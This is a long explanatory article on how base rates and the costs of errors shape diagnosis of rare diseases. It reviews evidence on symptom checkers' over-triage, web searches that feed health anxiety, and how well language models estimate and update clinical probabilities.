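When Yamin and colleagues stated a ratio in the prompt, the more capable GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough. Older models do much worse. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2024 the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. They used three different wordings to state how serious a missed case was relative to a false alarm. The answers shifted correctly as each error became more serious in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Developers therefore need to check that stating the relative seriousness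 of errors changes a model's advice.

### What patients want

Two patients with the same probability of disease may reasonably make different choices. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the harm of treatment by how bad the patient considers it compared with the harm of the disease. Suppose a disease seriously harms 25% of untreated patients, and a drug prevents 80% of that harm but causes serious bleeding in 2% of people who take it. The threshold for treatment is 2% / (80% × 25%), or 10%, if the patient considers the two harms equally bad, and 20% if the patient considers the bleeding twice as bad.

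Many patients want to be tested even when the chance of disease is very low. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 87% of patients who read about symptoms with a 1% risk of cancer chose to have a test, and 89% did so at a 10% risk. Patients were more selective about colonoscopy, an unpleasant examination of the bowel, which 81% chose at a 1% risk and 89% at 10%. NICE usually recommends an urgent referral at a 3% risk, so most of these patients would want a test at a third of that threshold.

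Those choices were hypothetical, and patients may have thought more about the benefits than the harms. *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms* found in Australian interviews that worry about cancer strongly motivated people to want a test, even for low-risk symptoms, while few were concerned about the risks of testing. A patient's preference is a better guide once the patient knows both the benefits and the harms.

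*Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making* describes how a doctor might discuss a brain scan with a 68-year-old man who has repeated vertigo and a normal examination. The doctor would tell him that a scan reveals something serious in 1 or 2 of every 100 people with dizziness, but that it can also raise false alarms or show something of unclear importance. The doctor would then ask whether he would rather wait, try supportive treatment or have a referral. A program could do the same, but it would have to ask for the patient's preference instead of applying a single built-in answer.

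### False alarms and the tests that follow

A test can harm patients later, through the follow-up care it leads to. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, surveyed 376 American doctors about incidental findings, which are results unrelated to the reason for the test. Almost all had seen such a finding lead to further calls, visits, tests or treatment, and 87% said that this had harmed their patients. Doctors most often reported psychological harm (68%), followed by the burden of treatment and financial cost. Fewer reported physical harm (16%).

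In the same survey, 91% of doctors had seen follow-up uncover something important that they could act on, such as an early cancer. But 31% saw fruitless follow-up at least once a month, while 15% saw useful follow-up that often. These figures rely on doctors' memories and do not measure what share of tests lead to harm. In a Swiss study, *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, follow-up cost an average of 197 francs per scan, more than the 180 francs for the scan itself.

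The formula still holds as long as C includes the later tests, but including them can reverse a decision. If 5% of healthy people get a false positive on the blood test and go on to have the biopsy, their biopsies add an average of 1 unit to C. C doubles to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.4%, so the test is still worth doing at 0.9%. If the false positive rate is 20%, C rises to 5 and the threshold to 1%, so the test is no longer worth doing.

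A doctor makes these decisions for one patient at a time, but a program may apply the same policy to millions. Scale alone does not change the threshold, because the benefits and harms grow together. But it does mean that a small error in estimating the harm of mentioning or testing for a disease can affect many people. Suppose a program's makers assume that mentioning a disease does no harm, so it tells a million people with headaches about a brain disease that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having. About ten of them have it. If 1% of the others get a scan as a result, the program has caused about 10,000 unnecessary scans.

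C can also rise as more people use a program. Extra referrals make everyone wait longer for a specialist, including people with rare diseases, for whom that wait is already a major cause of delay. A threshold that works for one clinic could be too low if a whole country used it.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The formula takes a single probability, but often the evidence only supports a range. In the rash example, uncertainty about the base rate put the patient's probability between 0.09% and 8%. This matters because the range includes the thresholds for both the blood test and the biopsy. A doctor who thought the highest and lowest base rates equally likely would get an average probability of about 4% and narrowly favour the biopsy. A more cautious doctor might instead compare the worst outcome of each choice. Asking about family history or finding a better base rate might narrow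 the range, and would be far less burdensome than a biopsy.

Another test can widen the range of probabilities a doctor considers for a disease, whether the result is positive or negative. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) examines this problem, called dilation. It can happen when nobody knows exactly how accurate the test is. Accuracy can be uncertain because researchers usually measure a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes.

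Their main example is an early study of chest CT scans for COVID-19, which covered 1,014 patients in Wuhan. The scan was positive in 580 of the 601 patients who had a positive PCR test, an apparent detection rate of 96.5%. It was also positive in 308 of the 413 patients with a negative PCR test. Obradović and Ziegler assume that PCR gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections, which means that it missed about 67 people in this group. The value of the scan depends on what it showed in those 67 people, and the study cannot reveal that:

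| | If the scan was positive in all 67 | If the scan was negative in all 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people with a positive scan | 97% | 87% |
| Uninfected people with a positive scan | 70% | 89% |

A positive scan is weak evidence of infection in the first case and very slight evidence against it in the second. Somewhere between the two, infected and uninfected people are equally likely to have a positive scan, so the scan provides no information. Dilation occurs exactly when a study's results are consistent with both a useless test and an informative one. If a patient had a one-in-three chance of infection before the scan, these figures put the chance at 32.8% to 41% after a positive result and 5% to 37% after a negative one. Both ranges include the original 33.3%.

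Obradović and Ziegler show that such a test can only hurt a doctor who judges each option by its worst case and always updates on the result. The doctor would do better to ignore at least one of the possible results, and so should decline the test even if it is free. That conclusion depends on the worst-case rule. A doctor who instead averaged over the test's possible accuracies would not expect to lose anything from a free test, but would have to decide how likely each accuracy was.

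Under the analysis's assumptions about PCR, this study's data could not rule out dilation, but that doesn't prove the scans were useless. A larger study of the same kind would not solve the problem, because it still would not show which people PCR had missed. Small studies can also produce dilation because they measure accuracy imprecisely. More patients would fix that, but for a rare disease there may be few to recruit.

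## How did symptom checkers handle rare diseases?

Diagnostic software was already using base rates in the early 1970s, when the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds wrote a program for patients with sudden abdominal pain. It stored how often each of about seven conditions caused such pain and how often each finding occurred in each condition. It applied Bayes' rule, treating the findings as independent. In a trial with 304 patients, its leading diagnosis was right in about 92% of cases, compared with about 80% for the most senior doctor involved.

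The program divided all the probability among the few conditions it covered. None of these were rare diseases, so it could not detect one or raise a false alarm about one. It would have given someone with acute porphyria, a rare inherited disorder that causes attacks of abdominal pain, a probable diagnosis of a more common condition.

INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases, many of them uncommon. Experts rated each pair of a finding and a disease in two ways. "Evoking strength" was how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and "frequency" was how often people with the disease had the finding. A disease gained points for findings that suggested it, and lost points for expected findings that the patient didn't have and for important findings that it couldn't explain.

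Evoking strength did not include a separate base rate. A finding can strongly suggest a disease because it rarely occurs in people without the disease or because the disease is common, and the score combined the two. Users therefore could not adapt the program to a clinic with a different mix of diseases by changing one number per disease. Researchers later converted the knowledge in the program's successor, QMR, into a probabilistic version with a base rate for each disease. They estimated those rates from hospital discharge records, which suit hospital patients better than people at home with a headache.

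Few clinicians used these programs routinely. An INTERNIST session could take more than an hour, and doctors had to translate each patient's story into the program's list of findings. De Dombal's program needed staff to record symptoms in a standard way, and it did less well in some hospitals outside Leeds.

### Common and uncommon conditions

Patients entered the findings into symptom checkers themselves. In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes, divided equally among emergencies, problems that needed a doctor less urgently and problems people could treat at home. The checkers put the right diagnosis first in 34% of tests and among the first 20 in 58%. In *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019) report that doctors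 who later worked through vignettes from the same study put the right diagnosis first in 72%.

*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 checkers. Average accuracy for the first diagnosis ranged from 19% to 38%. The same product's accuracy could vary widely between studies. WebMD's checker was right for 3% of emergency patients with hepatitis C in one study and 53% of a set of Australian vignettes in another. Six of the ten studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

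The Australian vignettes came from a 2020 audit that separated common conditions from uncommon ones. Its researchers entered 48 cases into 36 checkers, 27 of which offered diagnoses.

| | Common conditions | Uncommon conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed first | 42% | 4% |
| Right diagnosis in the top three | 60% | 7% |
| Right diagnosis in the top ten | 68% | 8% |
| Right advice on urgency | 51% | 41% |

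Many of the uncommon diseases were probably missing from the checkers altogether, or the checkers matched them badly to the symptoms. Checkers made overseas, for example, did not cover Ross River virus, a mosquito-borne infection found in Australia. If the checkers had recognised the diseases but ranked them low because they gave base rates too much weight, the diseases should often have appeared in the top ten. But extending the list from one diagnosis to ten raised the success rate only from 4% to 8%.

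Only seven vignettes described uncommon conditions, so a few awkward cases could have produced much of the gap. "Uncommon" also meant uncommon in Australian practice, a much looser standard than the European definition of a rare disease. The smaller gap in advice on urgency is more encouraging, because a checker can direct someone to the right care without naming the disease.

Some failures were unrelated to rarity. When the researchers entered only chest pain into one checker, it listed 51 possible causes, with heart attack second. When they added sweating and breathlessness, which make a heart attack more likely, it listed none. A program that applied Bayes' rule would have moved heart attack up the list.

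### Why cautious advice leads to over-triage

Checkers in the 2015 audit gave the right advice in 80% of emergencies, but in only 33% of cases that people could have treated at home. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* tested members of the public on the same vignettes. They recognised 68% of emergencies and 47% of self-care cases, a smaller gap than the average checker's 81% and 31%. In the Australian audit, checkers gave the right advice in 63% of emergencies, 56% of urgent cases, 30% of non-urgent cases and 40% of self-care cases.

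The maker of a symptom checker has good reason to be cautious. A missed heart attack can kill a user and draw press coverage, while an unnecessary visit burdens the user and the hospital rather than the maker. In the threshold formula, the maker therefore gives B a very high value and C a low one, which lowers the action threshold.

Rules that each look harmless to a checker's makers can also produce many false alarms when combined. Suppose a checker asks about twenty warning signs and recommends emergency care if the user has any of them. If each sign occurs independently in 2% of people without an emergency, about a third of those people will have at least one. Among 10,000 users, 100 of whom have a real emergency, the checker would send about 3,300 people to hospital unnecessarily. Even if it caught all 100 emergencies, only about 3% of its emergency advice would be right.

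Basing the advice on the most dangerous disease in the list has a similar effect, because a longer list is more likely to contain a dangerous one. The advice should depend on how probable the dangerous diseases are, not just whether they appear.

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, repeated the 2015 audit with the same 45 vignettes and the checkers available in 2020. These results leave out checkers that never recommended self-care:

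| | 2015 (11 checkers) | 2020 (17 checkers) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Less urgent cases sent to emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Self-care cases told to seek any professional care | 54% | 54% |

The newer checkers sent far fewer people to hospital unnecessarily, but they missed about twice the share of emergencies. The checkers' median accuracy hardly changed (59% in 2015 and 56% in 2020). A higher threshold for sending people to hospital would produce this pattern without any improvement in distinguishing emergencies from other cases. However, only eight checkers were in both audits, so part of the change comes from comparing different products.

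Better diagnosis alone would not have fixed the advice on urgency. When a checker put the right diagnosis first in the 2020 tests, it still gave the wrong advice on urgency 38% of the time. About half of those errors were over-triage and half under-triage, whereas in 2015 nine in ten had been over-triage.

Studies of real patients also found over-triage. Chambers and colleagues describe a Dutch system that told 85% of users to see a doctor, including people whose symptoms were suitable for self-care. At a British student health centre, a self-assessment tool agreed with the doctor about urgency in 39% of cases, recommended more urgent care in 56%, and recommended less urgent care in 5%. Most students are young and healthy, so a tool with rules written for the general population will tend to overestimate their risk.

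### When companies test their own products

In December 2020, Ada Health (2020) announced the results of a peer-reviewed comparison between its own symptom checker and seven others. A team led by the company tested the apps on 200 vignettes and gave the same cases to seven British family doctors in mock telephone consultations. The doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 82% of cases, on average. Ada had the highest score among the apps at 70.5%, followed by Buoy at 43%, and the lowest score was 23.5%.

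Ada paid for the study, and two of the three doctors who wrote the vignettes were its employees. Outside doctors reviewed the vignettes, doctors who had never worked for Ada entered them into the apps, and the panel that marked the answers did not know which app had produced them. These precautions don't rule out the possibility that Ada's employees wrote the kinds of cases that Ada's app handled well.

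The scores also depended on how missing answers were counted. Babylon, a British rival, scored 32%, but it offered a diagnosis for only 51.5% of the vignettes, and the researchers counted every missing answer as a failure. It was right in about 62% of the cases it answered, compared with 71% for Ada. The 62% figure is a fairer measure of how well the program reasons, although Babylon may have declined the harder cases. Someone choosing an app, however, needs the 32% figure, because the app may not cover them.

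The study classed advice on urgency as "safe" if it was right, too cautious, or no more than one level too relaxed. An app that told everyone to go to hospital would have scored 100%. The seven apps with usable advice averaged 90%, which Wallace and colleagues give as the top of their range for triage accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with the 57% in the 2015 audit or the 49% in the Australian one, because those audits counted only the correct level of care as a success.

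Babylon's own evaluation had more favourable results, with its app choosing the right level of care for 88% of vignettes, compared with 76% for doctors and 74% for nurses. Chambers and colleagues found that only the company's studies clearly showed software matching or beating health professionals on triage, and they advise particular caution about commercial reports without independent peer review.

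A result can be correct even if a company was involved in the study. Schmieding and colleagues, who worked at universities, found that Ada was one of only four checkers out of 22 that beat the typical member of the public both at recognising emergencies and at ruling them out. But makers can favour their product through the choice of cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) tested a Swedish checker on cases that staff had already got wrong over the telephone, and its research team included employees of Platform24, a digital healthcare company. Such a test can show whether software would catch known human mistakes, but not whether the software is safer overall, because the test leaves out cases that people got right and the software might get wrong.

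### What a few dozen vignettes cannot show

These audits measured how often symptom checkers missed diseases, but not how often they would suggest a rare disease to an ordinary user who didn't have it. Every vignette described someone with a condition, and the researchers counted whether the checker named it, without counting wrong suggestions. A checker that listed the right diagnosis alongside nine frightening and improbable diseases therefore got the same top-ten score as one that listed it alongside nine sensible alternatives.

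Even an audit that counted those false alarms would need far more cases. If a checker never wrongly suggested a brain tumour in 48 vignettes, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, or 60,000 people among a million users.

The case mix also distorts the overall scores. In the 2015 audit, a third of the vignettes were emergencies and 19 of the 45 described uncommon conditions, far higher shares than a family doctor would normally see. If 5% of a checker's users had an emergency, 35% needed a doctor less urgently and 60% could look after themselves, the same checkers would give the right advice to about 43% of users, instead of the audit's 57%.

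Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* reports that independent doctors varied significantly in their answers to the same set of vignettes. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* reports the criticism that patients may describe their symptoms differently from the clinicians who write the cases. Schmieding and colleagues warn that developers may have trained their apps on the 2015 vignettes, because these are public. That could explain some of the rise in the typical checker's accuracy for the first diagnosis, from 36% in 2015 to 46% in 2020.

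None of these audits included a chatbot such as ChatGPT Health, so their scores are a poor guide to what language models can do.

### From a headache to a brain tumour

Many people type their symptoms into a search engine, which ranks web pages rather than diseases. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz measured how often web pages mentioned a symptom together with each of three possible causes, one serious and two usually harmless, and worked out how the mentions divided among them. They did this for a random sample of 40 million pages, the top ten results from Microsoft's general search engine, and the top ten from its specialist health site.

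| Symptom and serious cause | Random web pages | General search | Health site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

About 1 American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour each year, and about 1 in 55,000 develops ALS. These rates are for the whole population, not for people with headaches or twitches, but that doesn't explain so large a difference. Even if half the population had headaches and every new brain tumour occurred in that half, their risk over a year would be only about 1 in 5,000.

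A disease's share of mentions does not measure its probability, and a page may bring up brain tumours only to reassure the reader. White and Horvitz excluded mentions with a negation close to the symptom, but that would not catch every reassurance. They were concerned that a worried reader might still treat the results as a diagnosis. The health site's results avoided false alarms about brain tumours and ALS by mentioning neither, but that would not have helped the few readers who had one of these diseases.

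White and Horvitz also studied the search logs of 8,732 people who had looked up common symptoms, to see when they went on to search for serious illnesses. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether someone was anxious or curious. In a separate survey of 515 Microsoft employees, 39% said their own symptoms had at some time made them worry that they had a serious condition when they did not. About one in five said searches for symptoms or basic conditions "often" or "always" led them to read about serious illnesses.

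## Where do language models get their base rates, and how good are they?

Language models learn from web pages like the ones White and Horvitz counted, and from books, journals and exam questions. They are trained to predict the next word of such text. How readily a model suggests a disease therefore depends partly on how often people write about the disease, which can differ greatly from how often people have it.

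### How writing distorts base rates

The number of times a disease appears in text equals the number of patients multiplied by the number of mentions per patient. For two diseases, this gives

ratio of mentions = ratio of patients × ratio of mentions per patient

Suppose a common infection affects a million patients a year and a rare disease affects 1,000. If doctors publish case reports on 1 in 100,000 of the patients with the infection and 1 in 20 of those with the rare disease, journals will receive 10 reports of the infection and 50 of the rare disease each year. The rare disease will have five times as many reports even though the infection is 1,000 times as common.

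Case reports favour unusual cases because few doctors write up a routine one and few journals would print it. Exam writers want cases that teach or test something. Fukushima and colleagues point out that quizzes for specialist radiologists favour rare diseases, unusual forms of common ones, conditions that mimic others and newly described diseases. A textbook may also give a rare disease as many pages as a common one.

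Fame matters too. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for demographic groups in the Pile, a large public collection of English text for training models. For 15 of the diseases, they could set the counts beside official US figures. Here are five of them:

| Disease | Mentions near words for men or women | Men affected per 10,000 | Women affected per 10,000 |
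|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 807,000 | 1,020 | 890 |
| High blood pressure | 502,000 | 2,610 | 2,530 |
| Heart attack | 494,000 | 400 | 210 |
| Arthritis | 251,000 | 1,890 | 2,370 |
| Deafness | 51,000 | 1,850 | 1,230 |

High blood pressure and heart attacks are mentioned about equally often, although roughly eight times as many people have high blood pressure. Diabetes is mentioned 16 times as often as deafness, although deafness is more common. The counts are rough because they depend on the search terms. "Visual anomalies" appeared only about 900 times, even though more than one American in ten has one, presumably because hardly anyone uses the phrase.

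People also write about claims because they are controversial. According to *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), Dolma, a collection of training text, contains about 46,000 documents that support the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Documents that refute the claim also mention vaccines and autism together, so counting how often the two words appear together can't distinguish a real risk from a well-known controversy.

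There may be very little text about the rarest diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), eight small models identified about 10% of the less rare diseases in a test collection but only 1.3% to 4.9% of the ultra-rare ones, with every disease counted equally. Diseases with few patients usually also have few published cases, and the study could not fully separate the effects of the two.

Models can learn more than word frequencies, though, because the same text also includes statements such as "this disease affects 1 person in 2,000." A model may therefore give the right figure when asked, yet still rank diagnoses in an order based more on case reports and exam questions than on that figure.

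### Do models know who gets which disease?

Chen and colleagues tested whether models link each disease to the right groups of people. This question is narrower than whether models rank diseases correctly against each other, which they did not test. They wrote sentences stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a given group, and measured the probability that each model gave to each sentence. They then ranked the groups by this probability and compared the ranking with the official figures.

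No model scored above 0.35 on a scale where 1 means the same order as the official figures, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The average for publicly available models such as Llama and Mistral was −0.06. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, ranked Asian Americans first and Hispanic Americans last for all 15 diseases, but in the official figures Asian Americans were the least affected of the five groups for 11 of them. Because the model's order hardly changed from arthritis to COVID-19, it probably has little to do with the diseases. It may only reflect which group names are most likely to appear in that kind of sentence.

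Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, asked models for probabilities more directly, using ten US datasets on subjects such as health, income and crime. One example is the chance that a moderately overweight 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke has diabetes. A score of 100 meant a model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real data, and 0 meant they were no better than a crude guess, such as 50% for everyone.

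On 63 questions that combined several characteristics, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models. But giving everyone the true population average would have scored 46, and Plečko and colleagues note that all the models would score close to zero if they had to beat that. This is a serious weakness for diagnosis, where the right base rate depends on the patient's age, sex and other characteristics. On 11 questions where GPT-4.1 had scored zero, it scored zero again when it could search the web.

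The test could not have measured knowledge of rare diseases, because models chose from bands five percentage points wide and the researchers counted the lowest band above zero as 2.5%. For a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000, 2.5% is 50 times too high.

Models seem to have similar trouble when they invent patients. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models with a US health survey. The responses did not match the pattern of illness in any real population.

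### Why the next word is not a diagnosis

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The probability of "pneumonia" after "the most likely diagnosis is" is the probability that this word comes next, though it is easy to mistake for the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

If 60 of 100 patients with identical symptoms have pneumonia, a careful doctor who must write down the most likely diagnosis will write "pneumonia" for all 100. A model that predicted this doctor's notes perfectly would give the word a probability of 100%, although the probability of the disease is 60%.

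The probabilities a language model gives to all the possible next words must add up to 100%, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability between them even though they are the same disease. The probabilities of different diseases can add up to more than 100%, because a patient can be almost certain to have both diabetes and high blood pressure.

Researchers can get around this in two simple ways. They can ask whether the patient has a particular disease and compare the model's probabilities for the answers "yes" and "no", or they can ask the model to state a percentage. The model is still predicting words in both cases, so only an experiment can show whether the numbers correspond to how often patients have the disease.

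Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using the records of 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Doctors had reviewed the records to establish who had sepsis, arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) or heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and blood results into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

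Neither method could distinguish patients with a disease from patients without it. When one patient from each group was chosen at random, the yes-or-no probability was higher for the patient with the disease 49.9% of the time, and the stated percentage was higher 50.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

Calibration was poor too. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the probabilities and how often patients actually had the disease:

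| | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| Yes-or-no probability, Mistral 7B | 7 | 18 | 21 |
| Yes-or-no probability, Llama 3 70B | 7 | 21 | 25 |
| Stated percentage, Mistral 7B | 27 | 43 | 59 |
| Stated percentage, Llama 3 70B | 28 | 25 | 77 |
| Conventional program trained on patient data | 9 | 2 | 10 |

The yes-or-no probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. This nearly constant estimate of one in three is closest to the truth for sepsis and furthest from it for heart failure, which explains why the gap grows as the disease becomes less common. The gap would be even larger for a rare disease.

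Llama's 77-point gap means it gave most patients a very high probability of heart failure, though only 11% of them had it. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the gap fell to 1 point. Sex is too weakly related to heart failure to justify such a large change. The smaller gap also doesn't show that the model had learned to diagnose heart failure, because a program that gave every patient an 11% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify which patients had it.

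The conventional program separated the patients better than any of the language-model methods, but it had the advantage of training on patients from the same group, so it could learn how common each disease was among them. The language models received one patient's data at a time, with nothing to indicate that 43% of the group had sepsis.

Examples can supply some of that information. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a language model working from tables of clinical data was right 49% of the time without examples and identified essentially none of the positive cases. With a few solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 82% for a conventional program.

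### GPT-4 and the practitioners' cases

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the cases from Morgan's survey of practitioners. They ran each case 100 times. The table gives GPT-4's median estimates, with the correct ranges in brackets:

| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
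|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 25% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 1% (0.2–0.3%) | 8% (3–9%) | 0.2% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 3% (1–4%) | 69% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–3%) |
| Urinary infection | 26% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

GPT-4 also answered the survey's version of the Harvard question. It almost always gave the right answer, 2%, while the practitioners' median answer was 95%. That question states the base rate and the false positive rate, so GPT-4 only had to do the calculation. In the other four cases it had to supply those numbers itself, and most of its estimates were too high.

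Working backwards from the medians shows where the errors came from. In the heart case, GPT-4 started from a reasonable prior of 3%, but moving from there to 69% implies a likelihood ratio of about 72 for the exercise test. The true value is between 2.0 and 2.7. The practitioners' figure was also too high, at 21. In the breast cancer case, GPT-4's prior was about four times too high, but it gave a positive mammogram an implied likelihood ratio of about 9, when the true value is at least 13. The two errors partly cancelled out, so the final estimate of 8% fell within the correct range despite both errors.

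The urinary case described a man with harmless bacteria, but the question labeled his condition a urinary tract infection. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 probably accepted the label. Some practitioners recognized that it was wrong.

Before the test and after a negative result, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' in every case. Some of that advantage came from GPT-4's consistency. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median estimate before the test (26%) was further from the truth than the practitioners' (20%), but the practitioners' average error was larger because their answers were so scattered. In Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities*, Rodman likened the model's process to people's quick judgements about probability rather than to an epidemiologist's calculations.

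### Telling a model where the patient is

Describing the setting in a prompt can change a model's base rates, even if the prompt gives no numbers. Fukushima and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on radiology quiz cases. Its three suggestions for a case included the right answer more often when the prompt mentioned the quiz, and less often when it described a primary care clinic, than when it gave no setting.

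The clinic prompt also reduced how often the right diagnosis came first, from 57.8% to 52.8%. The quiz prompt raised that figure only to 60.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of the quiz prompt's benefit came from moving the right disease into second or third place.

One patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection, associated with a contraceptive coil. When the prompt gave no setting, the model listed pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and bowel cancer. With the quiz prompt, actinomycosis replaced pelvic inflammatory disease at the top, and the other two stayed on the list. With the clinic prompt, the model left out actinomycosis again.

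An answer that is right for a clinic can score badly in a quiz. Suppose a scan result is ten times as likely in a rare disease as in a common one. In a quiz that features both diseases equally often, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the rare disease, so the model should put it first. In a clinic where the common disease has 200 times as many patients, the odds are 10 to 200, so only about 5% of patients with that scan result have the rare disease, and the model should put the common one first. But if researchers test the clinic answer only on cases of the rare disease, they will mark it wrong every time, because the test leaves out the patients for whom it would be right.

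The quiz prompt also stated that rare diseases were more likely and typical cases of common diseases less likely, so the model may simply have followed that hint. The clinic prompt said nothing about which diseases to expect, so the model's move towards common diseases is better evidence that it had learned to associate a primary care clinic with them. Fukushima and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and the model may have seen some of the cases in training, since the journal had published them all.

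### Revising an earlier estimate

In a long conversation or a hospital stay, a model's earlier estimate can become part of the prompt for its next one. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, models estimated each patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours.

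In one experiment, researchers kept the patient's current measurements the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. When they raised it from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average. When they repeated the experiment with a different outcome, the need for drugs to support blood pressure, the shift was 24 points.

Whether a 26-point shift is too large depends on what the earlier number represents. If it summarised separate evidence, such as an examination that the current measurements did not cover, it should have had a large effect. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, and if the current measurements were uninformative, the two final estimates should stay 80 points apart. In this experiment, the number contained no information about the patient. The researchers chose it and left the reasons for it blank, so the ideal shift was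 zero, although this could not be inferred from the model's input. The result shows that an unexplained number can shift a model's estimate, but not how well the model would use a real base rate.

Zeng and Zhang also let models see their own earlier assessments, as they might in a hospital. Seeing these made 46% of later estimates less accurate and 30% more accurate for Qwen3-8B, the small model they used for most of their experiments. The average error increased in all eight models they tested. A warning that the earlier assessment might be wrong made Qwen3-8B rely on it slightly less but did not improve its accuracy.

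Qwen3-8B also responded more strongly to bad findings than to good ones. When the researchers made a patient's breathing much worse, the estimated risk rose by 45 points, but an equally large improvement lowered it by only 26. This was partly because some estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but an imbalance remained after the researchers adjusted for that. A diagnostic assistant that behaved the same way might be slow to drop a rare disease from its list after reassuring results.

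Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested updating on problems where they could calculate the right answer. In one, seven open models watched 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each one. If a model starts with no view about the bias, the probability of heads should be

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After two heads in eight flips, the estimated probability of heads should be 30%. The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

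Some of that overshooting may come from how the researchers measured the models' estimates. They asked each model for a prediction and took the probability it gave to "heads" as its estimate. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads, just as "pneumonia" was always the best single diagnosis for the 100 patients. A model that had learned to give the best answer could therefore put nearly all the probability on "heads" even if it had judged the coin correctly.

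In another problem, the models had to identify which of four types of film viewer a person was and then predict that person's rating of a new film. Llama 3 70B identified the type better than the 3-billion-parameter version did, but its predicted ratings were further from the correct probabilities. A diagnostic model would make the equivalent mistake if it recognised that a patient belonged to a high-risk group but then applied the wrong base rate.

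The models also sorted 100 medical cases by urgency. When patients described their symptoms accurately, the models wrongly classified 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases as emergencies. The larger models tended to underestimate the urgency of patients who only needed observation, classifying them as routine.

### What carries over to current models?

None of the main experiments above used a current leading model. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The recent studies by Zeng and Zhang and by Samanta and colleagues used open models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were not always better in these studies. Zeng and Zhang compared two sizes each of Qwen3 and MedGemma, a medical model. The larger Qwen3 was less prone to harmful revisions than the smaller one, but the larger MedGemma was more prone to them.

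The near-chance results of Gao and colleagues are a poor guide to what leading models can do now. The newer models in the study by Yamin and colleagues were good at ranking patients by urgency. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was right every time it gave an answer a probability of at least 90%. Those answers covered almost all the exam questions and 44% of a set of diagnostic cases. The probabilities given by small models run on the researchers' own computers were still a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

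That is good evidence that GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities track the reliability of its answers, though the set of diagnostic cases was small. If it contained 52 cases, about 23 of them received a probability of 90% or more, and a perfect score on 23 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. Exam questions and written cases also have a different mix of conditions from a family doctor's clinic, so a model could be well calibrated on them and still overestimate rare diseases in the clinic.

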